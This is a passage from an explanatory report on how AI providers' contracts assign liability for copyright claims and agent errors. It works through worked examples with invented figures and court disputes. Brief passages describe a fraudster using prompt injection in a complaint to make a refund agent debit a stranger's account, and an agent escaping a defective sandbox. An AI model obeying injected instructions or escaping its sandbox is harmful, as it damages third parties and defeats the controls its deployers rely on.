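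The trademark exclusion affects most businesses because they use output to sell things. For example, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*, Microsoft's commitment would not cover a generated logo that accidentally resembles an existing one. A shop that lets an agent design brand names or logos should arrange its own trademark search.

Most of these disputes depend on evidence that only the deployer can keep. AWS requires enough records to decide whether the customer qualifies, and Microsoft asks for the test report. A deployer should save the original and edited versions of each published output, along with the input, the model's name and the filter settings at the time.

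### What the conditions buy

The usual danger of an indemnity is that the protected party stops taking care. A provider that paid every copyright claim would encourage customers to switch off filters that occasionally block useful answers. The provider can instead cover only claims that arise while the filters are on, so that customers who switch them off bear the added risk themselves.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop could face a $500,000 copyright judgment. The yearly chance of that judgment is 2% with filters off and 0.5% with filters on, so the expected yearly loss is $10,000 with filters off and $2,500 with them on. Let *c* be the yearly cost of the filters to the shop, mostly from blocked and delayed answers.

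| Arrangement | The shop keeps the filters on if |
|---|---|
| No indemnity | *c* is below $7,500 |
| Indemnity without conditions | the filters cost it nothing |
| Indemnity only with filters on | *c* is below $10,000 |

Without an indemnity, the shop compares the cost of the filters with the $7,500 of expected loss they prevent. With a conditional indemnity, it compares that cost with the full $10,000 it would bear if it switched them off. The condition therefore gives the shop a stronger incentive to use filters than having no indemnity would. That incentive can be too strong, because the shop would accept filters costing $9,000 that prevent only $7,500 of expected loss.

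The provider pays the remaining $2,500. It can reduce that amount by removing repeated works from its training data or building better filters, and the shop can do neither. So, at least in principle, each party pays for the failures it is better placed to prevent.

This depends on the shop trusting the promise. Let *q* be the shop's estimate of the probability that the provider will pay when the filters are on. The shop expects to pay (1 − *q*) × $2,500 itself, so it keeps the filters on if *c* is below $10,000 minus that amount. If *q* is zero, the threshold falls to $7,500, the same as with no indemnity. Vague exclusions for edited or combined output lower *q*, which weakens the shop's extra reason to use filters. They also weaken the provider's reason to clean its training data, since the provider expects to pay less often.

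Berry (2025), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, expects few customers to meet Microsoft's conditions and thinks compliance will probably require extra services, training and expense. If so, many customers who believe they are covered are not. The published terms do not show how many claims providers have accepted or refused, so they cannot confirm or refute Berry's view.

The providers also require different amounts of care from customers. Microsoft requires instructions, testing and filters. It can add requirements, and usually gives customers six months to comply. The testing condition makes sense because only the deployer can see how its own application uses the model. Anthropic does not name a filter, so its indemnity gives customers less reason to take precautions and relies more on safeguards that Anthropic runs itself. This helps small deployers because they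 have fewer settings to get wrong.

### Why copyright and not agent errors

AWS's service terms treat copyright infringement differently from harm caused by an agent's actions. AWS accepts uncapped liability if the output of an indemnified Amazon service infringes copyright. But a customer that uses AgentCore Payments, a preview service that helps agents make payments, is "solely responsible" for any resulting transactions and disputes. ConductAtlas records that AWS added its DevOps Agent and Security Agent to the indemnified services on 20 August 2026. The indemnity protects a customer if the DevOps Agent writes infringing code, but not if it deletes the customer's database.

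Tech Newsday's *Microsoft announces Copilot Copyright Commitment* reports that Microsoft justified covering copyright by saying that it charges for its Copilots, so the legal problems they create should be its problem. The reasoning is attractive, but it would also apply to mistakes made by agents, which customers pay for too.

A better explanation is that software companies were already giving intellectual property indemnities. Suggs and Venables wrote that Google had always offered one as standard, and OpenAI's August 2023 terms included one that did not yet cover outputs. Providers could respond to copyright worries by widening a familiar clause. They had no comparable promise to extend to a program's bad decisions, since the software industry has long disclaimed responsibility for errors.

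Customer demand probably determined the timing. Suggs and Venables said that customers had asked for explicit assurance about training data. OpenAI changed its position between August and November 2023, while its rivals were announcing similar promises. Its models can hardly have become much less likely to copy in those eleven weeks, so competition fits the dates better than a change in risk does. This also suggests that providers could cover some agent errors if enough large buyers insisted, although risks that cost more to cover would require more pressure.

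Who controls a risk explains what the indemnity covers and excludes better than it explains why providers offer one. The customer can't inspect the training data, and the exclusions mostly concern things the customer can control, such as inputs, edits and filter settings. But some agent errors also originate in the model, and the provider offers no indemnity for them. If the refund agent misreads a clear returns policy, the shop can't repair the model, just as it can't remove a copied article from the training data.

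Another possible reason is that copyright claims are easier to verify. A third party has to bring the claim, and either a court has to decide it or the provider has to approve a settlement, so the customer cannot get paid just by reporting a large loss. By contrast, mistaken refunds are the shop's own loss, and the provider would have to rely heavily on the shop's records to verify them. This is a fair objection to covering a deployer's own losses, but it does not explain why providers also refuse to cover outsiders' claims, such as a claim from the stranger whose account the agent debited. The stranger would have to prove the loss too.

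Cost is the most plausible remaining explanation for why providers cover copyright claims but not agent errors. A provider already has to defend its training practices against copyright owners, and it can reuse much of that work when an owner sues a customer. A case about an agent's mistaken payment depends on the customer's permissions, instructions and records, so the provider could reuse very little from earlier cases. Agent errors may also be far more frequent than copyright suits against deployers, although the providers' terms give no figures for either. Even if cost and frequency are the obstacles, they do not justify refusing to cover every kind of agent loss, because a provider could still offer narrow cover for a defined error with a low limit.

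### A proposal to look at the training data instead

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026), Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, considers OpenAI's exclusions for modified output and unlicensed inputs sensible, but warns that applying them could require a complex forensic reconstruction of how the user, the model and other tools produced the work. Cohen proposes a simpler rule for copyright, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in its training data. This is a proposal for how liability should be assigned and does not describe current law.

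The rule comes from a mathematical account of who is to blame for copying. In a hypothetical setting that Cohen calls a clean room, the provider retrains the model without a certain copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless at level *β* if, with any such model, they would have at most a *β* chance of producing something substantially similar to that work or to any other protected work absent from the training data.

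Cohen then proves a limit on how often that user will copy with the real model. The proof requires differentially private training, which restricts how much any one item in the data can influence the model. It also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. Leaving out two small terms, the chance of copying is at most

*e*^*ε* × *N* × *β*,

where *N* is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data and *ε* measures the influence a single item can have. If *ε* is 5, *N* is 200,000 and *β* is one in a billion, the limit is about 3%. If *β* is one in a million, the formula gives a figure above 100% and guarantees nothing. Cohen's own example, in which one in a million is enough to keep the risk at 10%, does not match the formula. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a *β* of one in a million or one in a billion,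 and the guarantee is useful only near the stricter end of that range.

The practical rule is easier to use than the theorem. Experts for both sides could count how often the work appears in the training data. The user would not have to prove what its filters were doing or whether an edit mattered. The provider could choose how much to spend on removing duplicates, and it could pass some of the liability to companies that sell it training data.

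Cohen accepts that a golden dataset large enough to train a foundation model is "hopeless", though one with tens of thousands of items seems feasible and could be used for fine-tuning. A court or a contract could count copies without meeting the theorem's conditions, but that rule would be less fair to users. An ordinary model may reproduce a work that appeared only once in its training data, and a blameless user would have to pay because the count was too low.

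The rule would also remove the customer's reason to take precautions. Famous works tend to appear most often in training data, and they are the easiest for users to recognise and request on purpose. A shop could therefore deliberately generate a famous cartoon character and make the provider pay. The knowledge and filter exclusions in today's indemnities prevent that. A provider could keep those two exclusions and replace the vaguer ones about edited or combined output with the count. Deployers would then still have a reason to use filters, and they would know more clearly when they are covered.

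## Reading the acceptable-use policy and the customer's own indemnity

The copyright indemnities protect a customer only while it meets its contractual obligations, many of which are in the acceptable-use policy. These policies forbid fraud, malware and weapons work, and require extra care in areas such as medicine and lending. Other clauses require a customer that breaks the policy to pay when someone sues the provider.

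### How a forbidden use becomes a debt

Suppose the furniture shop lets an agent built on Claude steer a mobile robot around its warehouse, and the robot's only speed limit is a line in the agent's instructions. The robot hits a visiting delivery driver, who sues Anthropic for negligence and wins $400,000 (again an invented figure). Several clauses of Anthropic's commercial terms then determine who pays.

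Section D.2 makes the Usage Policy part of the contract and lets the shop and its end users use the service only if they comply with that policy. For robots that move among people, the policy requires the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce any speed limit, so the shop is in breach.

Section K.2 requires the shop to defend Anthropic against any third-party claim related to a use that violates the policy, and to pay the judgment. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so the shop owes the full $400,000 although its yearly fees are $40,000. If Anthropic claimed for its own loss from the same breach, the cap would limit its recovery to $40,000.

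The breach can also weaken the shop's own copyright cover. If a photographer sues over a generated picture, the exclusion for breach in K.3 should not matter, because the robot had nothing to do with the picture. But K.1 covers only paid use "in accordance with these Terms", whether or not the breach helped cause the claim. If the agent that made the picture was breaking an unrelated rule in the policy, Anthropic would have an argument for refusing the claim.

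Finally, section I.3 lets Anthropic suspend access once it reasonably believes that the shop or an end user is violating the policy. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give notice, but a suspension can take effect at once, whereas termination for a material breach requires giving the shop 30 days to fix the breach. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, so if the refund agent goes offline in the week before Christmas, the shop bears the lost sales.

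The shop could still be liable under K.2 if it fitted a speed limiter. The section also covers claims related to the customer's inputs, even if the customer breached nothing, so Anthropic could point to an error in the floor plan that the shop gave the agent. The policy forbids any use that violates applicable law, so breaking a workplace-safety rule also breaches the policy. K.2 extends to end users as well. The policy prohibits prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to a model through the text it reads. If a fraudster uses a complaint to make the refund agent debit a stranger's account, and the stranger sues Anthropic, the shop may have to pay because one of its users breached the policy.

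K.3 gives the shop some relief where the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract, but it does not mention negligence. The shop could argue that negligence is a violation of law, but that reading would defeat the indemnity in most cases where a court orders Anthropic to pay, so an arbitrator might well reject it. If the governing law enforces the clause as Anthropic would read it, the shop pays even for Anthropic's careless mistake in training the model.

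The May 2025 agreement of OpenAI reaches a similar result with fewer conditions.

| Step | Anthropic, commercial terms | OpenAI, Services Agreement of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy binds the customer | D.2 | 3.3(a) |
| The customer pays for claims against the provider | K.2: claims related to inputs, or to use that violates the policy | 13.2: claims related to a breach, to the customer's applications, or to inputs and outputs |
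| Exception for the provider's own fault | K.3: fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law, breach | None in 13.2 |
| Cap on that payment | None (L.3.b) | None (14.2) |
| Suspension | I.3: on reasonable belief; no liability for losses | 8.2: on a violation; OpenAI must try to restore access promptly |

The warehouse system is one of the shop's applications, so under OpenAI's terms the shop would owe the $400,000 even if it had installed every safeguard. Including outputs partly reverses OpenAI's November 2023 terms, which limited that part of the indemnity to inputs. Copyright aside, if an output defames someone who then sues OpenAI, the shop must pay.

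A customer that breaks the policy also faces a wider claim by OpenAI, because the exclusion of consequential damages does not protect a customer that breaches section 3.3. OpenAI could therefore claim lost profits, up to the cap. The May 2025 text is better for the customer in one respect. The 2023 terms withdrew OpenAI's infringement indemnity to the extent that a claim arose from the customer's failure to comply with the agreement, but section 13.1 of the newer text has no such general exclusion.

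An application vendor can add another indemnity to the chain. Linear, which sells project-tracking software to engineering teams, added mutual indemnities when it introduced terms for AI features. According to Linear's *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026), it will defend customers against infringement claims, and customers take on reciprocal obligations. The new terms bound existing customers from 11 July 2026, or earlier if they used Linear's coding sessions or metered AI services. An employee who tried one of these services could therefore commit their employer to an indemnity before its legal department had read the terms.

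### What the policies require for high-risk uses and agents

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its present form on 12 November 2026, the date recorded in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It lists eleven areas in which a recommendation about an individual is high-risk, including medical treatment, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. It also covers equipment that could injure someone. Customers must apply three controls:

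- A qualified person must meaningfully review a recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to implement a decision.
- The individual concerned must learn that AI produced the recommendation.
- For physical actions, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and operating limits must not depend on the model.

Ordinary refunds are not on the list, so the shop's agent needs no reviewer under these rules. It must still tell shoppers at the start of a chat, or in the product's interface, that they are dealing with AI. If the shop lets the agent offer instalment credit, a qualified person must review its credit decisions. Software that only applies a fixed formula, with no judgment by the model, is exempt.

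Where the law permits, an insurer may let an agent pay a claim in full without review, but a person must review any reduced payment or refusal. Reviewers then spend their time on decisions where an error would hurt the claimant, although the insurer relies on the agent not to overpay.

A customer that set up its controls in 2025 may need to revise them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from August that year, limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current requirements have no such limit, so a firm that uses Claude to rank job applicants internally now needs a qualified reviewer, even if no applicant sees the model's output.

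OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The corresponding rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) referred to "decisions". The new text includes transactions and submissions, so it covers an agent that files a form or moves money even if no one has made a separate decision. The rule applies to steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other consequential interests. It is unclear whether refusing a $3,000 refund qualifies, and Anthropic's longer list is easier to apply. OpenAI's service terms separately make users of its agentic features responsible for appropriate oversight.

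Some of these duties apply regardless of the contract. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that California and other states already require licensed professionals to oversee generative AI in health care. A hospital that ignores the policy may therefore also be breaking the law. The contract mainly adds that the hospital may have to pay for a claim against the provider.

### What earlier studies found

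The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published *Can we rely on information sharing?* on 25 October 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The paper tested one argument from those negotiations against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The argument was that the Act needed to regulate only the companies at the end of the supply chain, because they would refuse to buy models without enough information and guarantees.

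It found no legally enforceable assurance of quality, reliability or accuracy in any of them. All five sold their services "as is" and excluded most types of damages. According to the text, all five also limited liability to $200 or the price paid, but the accompanying table shows this limit for only four. Anthropic had the broadest customer indemnity, covering essentially any claim related to a business's access to its models, whether or not the business had broken the terms.

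The analysis is good evidence that buyers were not getting guarantees through standard contracts. It is weaker evidence about business contracts, because some of the documents, such as the terms for Inflection's Pi chatbot, governed consumer products. It also did not examine negotiated agreements or technical documentation, where a developer can share information without promising that it is correct.

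*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, April 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released their main models' weights. It catalogued forbidden uses but did not measure indemnities or caps. Eight policies prohibited uses in regulated fields, such as legal, medical or financial advice. Klyman saw the policies as a way to pass responsibility to users and downstream developers, some of whom were poorly placed to prevent harm.

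Klyman found very little information on how developers enforced their policies. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford study of ten leading developers, had found that all ten published their forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these bans and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Klyman's wider survey found the same lack of disclosure at other developers. It was also unclear whether a cloud company that resold a model had to enforce the original developer's policy.

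Contracts have changed since, and not only on copyright. Anthropic has narrowed its customer indemnity to inputs and specified breaches, so the one in OpenAI's May 2025 terms is now broader. Both companies' liability caps can now far exceed $200. According to Klyman, the AI Act requires providers to give their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but it does not require them to enforce those policies. The main warranty finding still largely holds, because OpenAI's promise that the service matches its documentation does not guarantee accurate output.

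### Whether the policies make deployers more careful

The customer's indemnity has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic cannot fit a speed limiter to a robot in a customer's warehouse, and the customer has too little reason to buy one if injured people sometimes sue Anthropic instead. Suppose a limiter cuts the yearly chance of a $400,000 judgment from 3% to 1%, which lowers the expected yearly loss from $12,000 to $4,000. Suppose also that half of injured people sue the customer and half sue Anthropic.

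| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the shop from fitting the limiter | Provider's expected cost once the shop has fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| No customer indemnity | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Indemnity only after a breach | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Indemnity in every case | $8,000 | Nothing |

A limiter that costs $7,000 a year is worth buying because it prevents $8,000 of expected loss. Without an indemnity, the shop would save only $4,000 and would not buy it. With either kind of indemnity, the shop would buy it, but only the indemnity that depends on a breach leaves the provider with a financial reason to make the model safer for careful customers.

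That advantage shrinks as more conduct counts as a breach. According to Klyman, every developer restricts unlawful uses. If almost any successful lawsuit involves some unlawful use or misconduct by an end user, an indemnity for breaches covers nearly every case. The shop then pays for failures it could not have prevented, such as a model's weak resistance to prompt injection, and the provider has less reason to fix them.

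Critics could also say that the policy gives the provider a legal defence without the provider ever having to enforce it. The provider can forbid a use at almost no cost, wait until someone is hurt, and then make the customer pay. The evidence on monitoring supports part of this criticism.

Providers do monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic has a safeguards team that looks for violations, and it may warn, throttle, suspend or ban a user. OpenAI also monitors its services and lets users appeal. But the changelog of its usage policies shows that in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications, which had given it an early chance to learn what each customer was building, and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Its current policies bring back advance approval for a few cases, including national-security uses and services that resell direct access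 to its models.

Anthropic's usage policy applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud companies, but under its service-specific terms, Anthropic has no technical access to inputs or outputs on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, except for models it designates as "Covered Models". For those models, it may retain and review customers' data for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to keep any. For other models, customers on these platforms owe the same indemnity, although Anthropic itself cannot see whether they comply with the policy. Klyman considers strict enforcement nearly impossible when a customer runs open weights locally.

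A more basic difficulty is that a provider's monitoring shows it only text, and many of the precautions leave no trace there. A provider can see a request for malware in the prompt, but it can't see that a speed limiter is missing or that a reviewer approves 300 rejections an hour without reading them. Section D.2 lets Anthropic ask a customer for information about its compliance, but the terms don't require it to. The rules requiring such precautions are most likely to be enforced in a lawsuit.

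A rule that no one enforces in advance can still change behaviour if the customer knows about it and expects to pay for breaking it. Klyman similarly argues that most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy despite gaps in enforcement. The requirement for independent speed limits can change the shop's behaviour because it specifies what to buy. A ban on all unlawful use gives the shop no new guidance and mainly determines who pays afterwards. A deployer reviewing a policy should therefore separate the specific precautions, which it can carry out and document, from the catch-all prohibitions, which it should try to remove from the indemnity.

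### A customer that refused the restrictions

Most deployers accept the policy as written, but the US Department of War (the Pentagon) did not. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

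The Department could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic did not dispute that. Instead, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it, even on non-military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

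The courts disagreed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. declined to pause the designation before it, while a California judge's block on the wider government ban remained in place. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

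ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

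The dispute is evidence against the view that use restrictions are only a paper defence, since Anthropic gave up a powerful customer to keep two of them. But Anthropic may have lost less than it appears. The April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites some evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal, including a message in which Amodei told staff that its app had risen to second place in the App Store. A public stand on two military uses also doesn't show how closely Anthropic checks whether a small lender reviews its credit decisions.

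OpenAI negotiated its own restriction and in March was revising its Pentagon contract to rule out domestic surveillance, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Anthropic's published policy now allows special terms for certain government customers, and OpenAI's allows them for partners it approves case by case. Klyman warned in 2024 that private contracts like these could mislead regulators and the public about how companies were using a model.

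The customer's complaint also deserves weight. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. An ordinary deployer has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Anthropic can suspend the deployer's agent under section I.3. Few deployers could get Anthropic to give up that right, but many could keep a second provider's model ready for the tasks that cannot stop.

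## Working out who pays when an agent fails

Providers wrote most of their standard clauses for models that produce text, so customers have to work out how those clauses apply when a model cancels a booking or pays a refund. Some companies have added clauses about an agent's actions, and those from OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company Docker all make the customer responsible.

### Clauses written for agents

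OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced a line of always-on agents on 29 September 2026. The next day the archive ConductAtlas detected a new section 14, "Dots and Agentic Features", in OpenAI's service terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Apps Used At Own Risk*. The section has three parts:

- Responsibility (14(a)): the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf".
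- Oversight (14(b)): the customer must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of what the agent does and writes.
- Purchases (14(c)): the customer is "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". It must give the agent guidance on purchases, monitor its accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

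The oversight duty is likely to cause the most disputes, because no one can be sure in advance how much review is appropriate. A business may think checking one refund in fifty is enough, but if the agent fails, an arbitrator would judge that choice knowing the outcome. Checking every action would remove much of the benefit of an agent that OpenAI advertises as able to work on its own. Too little oversight could also breach the contract, which would trigger the customer's indemnity under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

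Section 14 leaves the customer some room to argue that OpenAI shares responsibility for what its agents do, though the disclaimers and the liability cap would still apply. OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps, but section 14 does not use the word "solely". The section applies to dots and "related agentic features" but does not define the second term, so it may not cover an agent that a customer builds on OpenAI's API.

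According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has a separate computer, users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Section 14 contains no promise that any of these precautions will work. A customer whose contract includes OpenAI's documentation warranty might be able to treat a published description of the check as a promise. A help page would be better evidence for this than a launch announcement.

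Many businesses now have these duties. On 2 December OpenAI made dots available worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans and turned them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An Enterprise customer may therefore be responsible for agents its staff use before anyone in the company has set limits on them.

Anthropic's consumer terms have covered agents since at least October 2025. They define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software, processing data and interacting with other systems. The user is responsible for all of them and warrants that directing Claude to take them will not break the law or Anthropic's policies. The user also accepts that actions may contain errors or not turn out as intended, and agrees not to rely on them without independent confirmation. Actions are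 hard to confirm in time, because a payment, for example, may already have gone through when the user checks it.

Anthropic's consumer terms exclude even direct damages, as far as the law permits, and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 and the last six months' fees. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The user must also indemnify Anthropic, without a stated limit, for losses related to the agent's actions.

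Anthropic's commercial terms do not separately define actions. They define outputs as the service's responses to inputs, so an instruction that Claude sends to a company's payment system is probably an output. A business customer has general duties to evaluate outputs and answer for its account, which put it in much the same position as a consumer, although those clauses do not mention agents.

Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, goes further in its subscription agreement (Docker, 2026), updated on 26 August. If an AI feature can act autonomously, the customer is solely responsible for each action "as if Customer had performed them directly", even if no one anticipated, authorised or could have foreseen it. Docker accepts no liability for any autonomous or semi-autonomous action.

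Under Docker's terms, if an agent deletes a customer's files, the deletion counts as the customer's own act, so the customer cannot argue that Docker's product did it. Docker also makes customers responsible for configuring its sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. The disclaimer appears broad enough to cover an agent that escaped because the sandbox itself was defective.

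Other clauses in the agreement reinforce this result. For AI features, an agent counts as one of the customer's "Users", and the customer is responsible for what its Users do. The customer must also comply with the usage policy of whichever model provider Docker relies on. Docker's infringement indemnity covers only US patents and copyrights, and excludes anything an agent generates or does. Docker does warrant that it has carried out reasonable due diligence on the outside suppliers of its AI features, but that warranty covers how Docker chose the suppliers and gives the customer little assurance about how an agent will behave.

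The earlier, February 2025 terms for Gordon, Docker's AI assistant, were milder (Docker, 2025). They made customers responsible for their use of "Agent Actions", including deciding whether an operation was appropriate, and disclaimed all warranties, but they did not treat the agent's actions as the customer's own.

Providers may also deny that they are the customer's legal agent, meaning a person or company that acts for another and owes it duties such as loyalty and care. A customer who was owed those duties could sue for breach of them without relying on a warranty. Loyal Agents, a research project that wants AI services to accept such duties, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. None expressly disclaimed a legal agency, but all four made users bear the risk of relying on the service, and paying for a subscription made no material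 difference. The business terms of OpenAI and xAI describe the parties as independent contractors. Consumers can therefore argue that either company is their agent, an argument its business customers have largely given up by contract, but the argument is weak when the provider has not accepted an agent's duties.

### A study of coding tools

Coding assistants were among the first widely used agents, and *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined how their terms allocate responsibility. It covered 14 documents from nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit and Claude, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and coded the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, data governance, and use and delegation. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

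All nine providers gave developers rights in the generated code, which they could generally use freely, but made them responsible for ensuring that it was correct and lawful. The providers differed more in what users had to indemnify. Replit's clause covered any loss Replit suffered because of a person's use of the platform. Cursor's was limited to unauthorised use, violations of law or of other people's rights, and content the user submitted. JetBrains' covered claims about the user's inputs and outputs, including when these were combined with other data.

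Treude concludes that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, "effectively collapsing 'delegation' into 'use'". Under these terms, a developer who accepts a suggested line of code has the same responsibility as one who lets an agent rewrite and release a whole program overnight. Treude proposes dividing responsibility by stage, so that a contract or a record could distinguish between starting a task, approving a plan, carrying it out and releasing the result.

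The existing approach has a reasonable defence. An employer answers to outsiders for a clerk's mistakes, and few people think delegating the work should excuse it. But the employer can retrain the clerk, whereas a deployer can usually only restrict the agent or change provider. The comparison supports holding the deployer responsible to the people its agent harms, but it doesn't settle how the deployer and the provider should divide the cost.

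Treude calls the findings preliminary, and the set of documents is uneven. It includes consumer terms from Anthropic and OpenAI, and for Amazon's coding tool only a service-level agreement from April 2023. The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers disagreed. But the conclusion about delegation is easy to check against the documents' wording, and OpenAI's later section 14 supports it. That section separates giving authority, setting limits and reviewing actions, but assigns all three to the customer.

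### A travel company's refund agent

A worked example shows how these clauses apply to a loss. A travel company pays Anthropic $240,000 a year for a Claude model and builds a refund agent on it. One weekend the agent misreads a hotel group's storm notice and cancels thousands of valid reservations. Some belong to the company's own customers, but others belong to outsiders who booked through other travel agencies, because the agent searched the hotel group's shared reservation system by surname and date.

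The company and all the figures are fictional and serve only as an illustration.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claims by outsiders whose rooms the agent cancelled | $2.4 million |
| Profits lost as customers leave | $1.2 million |
| Rebooking the company's own customers | $0.4 million |
| Investigation, extra staff and notices | $0.1 million |
| Total | $4.1 million |

We assume the company bought the model directly from Anthropic on its public commercial terms and is based in the United States, so California law applies and an arbitrator in San Francisco decides disputes. We also assume none of the features it used were in beta. If they were, Anthropic would owe at most $1,000.

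The guests sue the travel company and win $2.4 million. Anthropic's indemnity in section K.1 covers only intellectual property claims, so it doesn't require Anthropic to pay the judgment. Section K.5 makes indemnification the only remedy for third-party claims that section K covers. Claims over cancelled hotel rooms aren't covered, so the company can still try to recover the $2.4 million from Anthropic as ordinary damages, along with its other losses.

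Anthropic never promised that the model would read a storm notice correctly, so the company can't claim that Anthropic broke a promise. The company's software also carried out each cancellation as soon as the model issued it, so Anthropic could reply that the company had agreed to evaluate outputs and didn't. Under the published terms, the company would therefore most likely recover nothing.

Treude's stages would describe the same failure in more detail. The company chose the task, gave the agent access to the reservation system and let it cancel reservations without individual approval. The model made the mistake while carrying out the task. Anthropic's terms don't distinguish between these stages, so the company bears the loss from the model's mistake as well as from its own decision not to have a reviewer.

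**The kind of loss.** Suppose the company proves a breach, perhaps by persuading the arbitrator that Anthropic tested the model carelessly. Section L.3 excludes lost profits, which removes $1.2 million from the claim. The $0.5 million spent on rebooking and response has a good chance of counting as direct loss. The $2.4 million paid to outsiders may or may not count as direct loss, like the furniture shop's mistaken refunds.

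The provable loss is therefore either $0.5 million or $2.9 million, depending on how the arbitrator classifies the outsiders' claims. Both figures exceed the $240,000 cap, so the company recovers only $240,000. It recovers about 6% of its total loss and bears the remaining $3.86 million.

The classification would matter if the company had negotiated a higher cap. With a cap of $2.4 million, it would recover $0.5 million on the narrow view of direct loss and $2.4 million on the wide one. A customer that pays for a higher cap should therefore ask for a clause listing which losses count as direct, including payments to outsiders.

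Anthropic caps liability at the fees paid "in the previous 12 months" but doesn't say what date to count back from. If a customer stops using Claude right after the failure and the arbitrator counts back from an award made 18 months later, the cap is zero. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading and use the year before the failure, but a customer can avoid the argument by having the date written into an order form.

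Anthropic's commercial terms also leave unclear whether two separate failures in a year share one cap. They refer to liability "for any damages", whereas its consumer terms refer to "total aggregate liability". The commercial wording most naturally describes a single limit for everything, but a customer with two unrelated losses could point to the difference and ask for a separate cap for each.

The guests may prefer to sue Anthropic instead, since it is the richer company. If they win $2.4 million, who ultimately pays depends on how broadly the customer's indemnity for inputs in section K.2 applies. The travel company gave the agent the storm notice and the reservation data, so Anthropic could argue that the claims relate to those inputs. If that argument succeeded, the travel company would owe the full $2.4 million, without any cap.

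The company could reply that the clause covers only claims about the data itself, such as a complaint that the company submitted someone's private records. If the arbitrator agreed, Anthropic would pay the $2.4 million and the company's loss would fall to $1.7 million. The amount in dispute is ten times the liability cap, so when an agent can harm outsiders, negotiators may want to spend more time on the scope of the customer's indemnity than on the cap.

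OpenAI's May 2025 terms would change some of these results. If a documented approval step failed to work, OpenAI would have broken a promise, and the company could seek the $240,000. Proof of gross negligence would lift the cap. But if the guests sued OpenAI, the company would owe the $2.4 million even without a breach, because its indemnity to OpenAI covers the company's own applications.

### The same loss as a copyright claim

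Now suppose the agent cancels nothing but sends customers hotel descriptions that the model has reproduced from a publisher's guidebooks. The publisher sues the travel company and wins $2.4 million. The company's other losses stay at $1.7 million, to keep the comparison simple.

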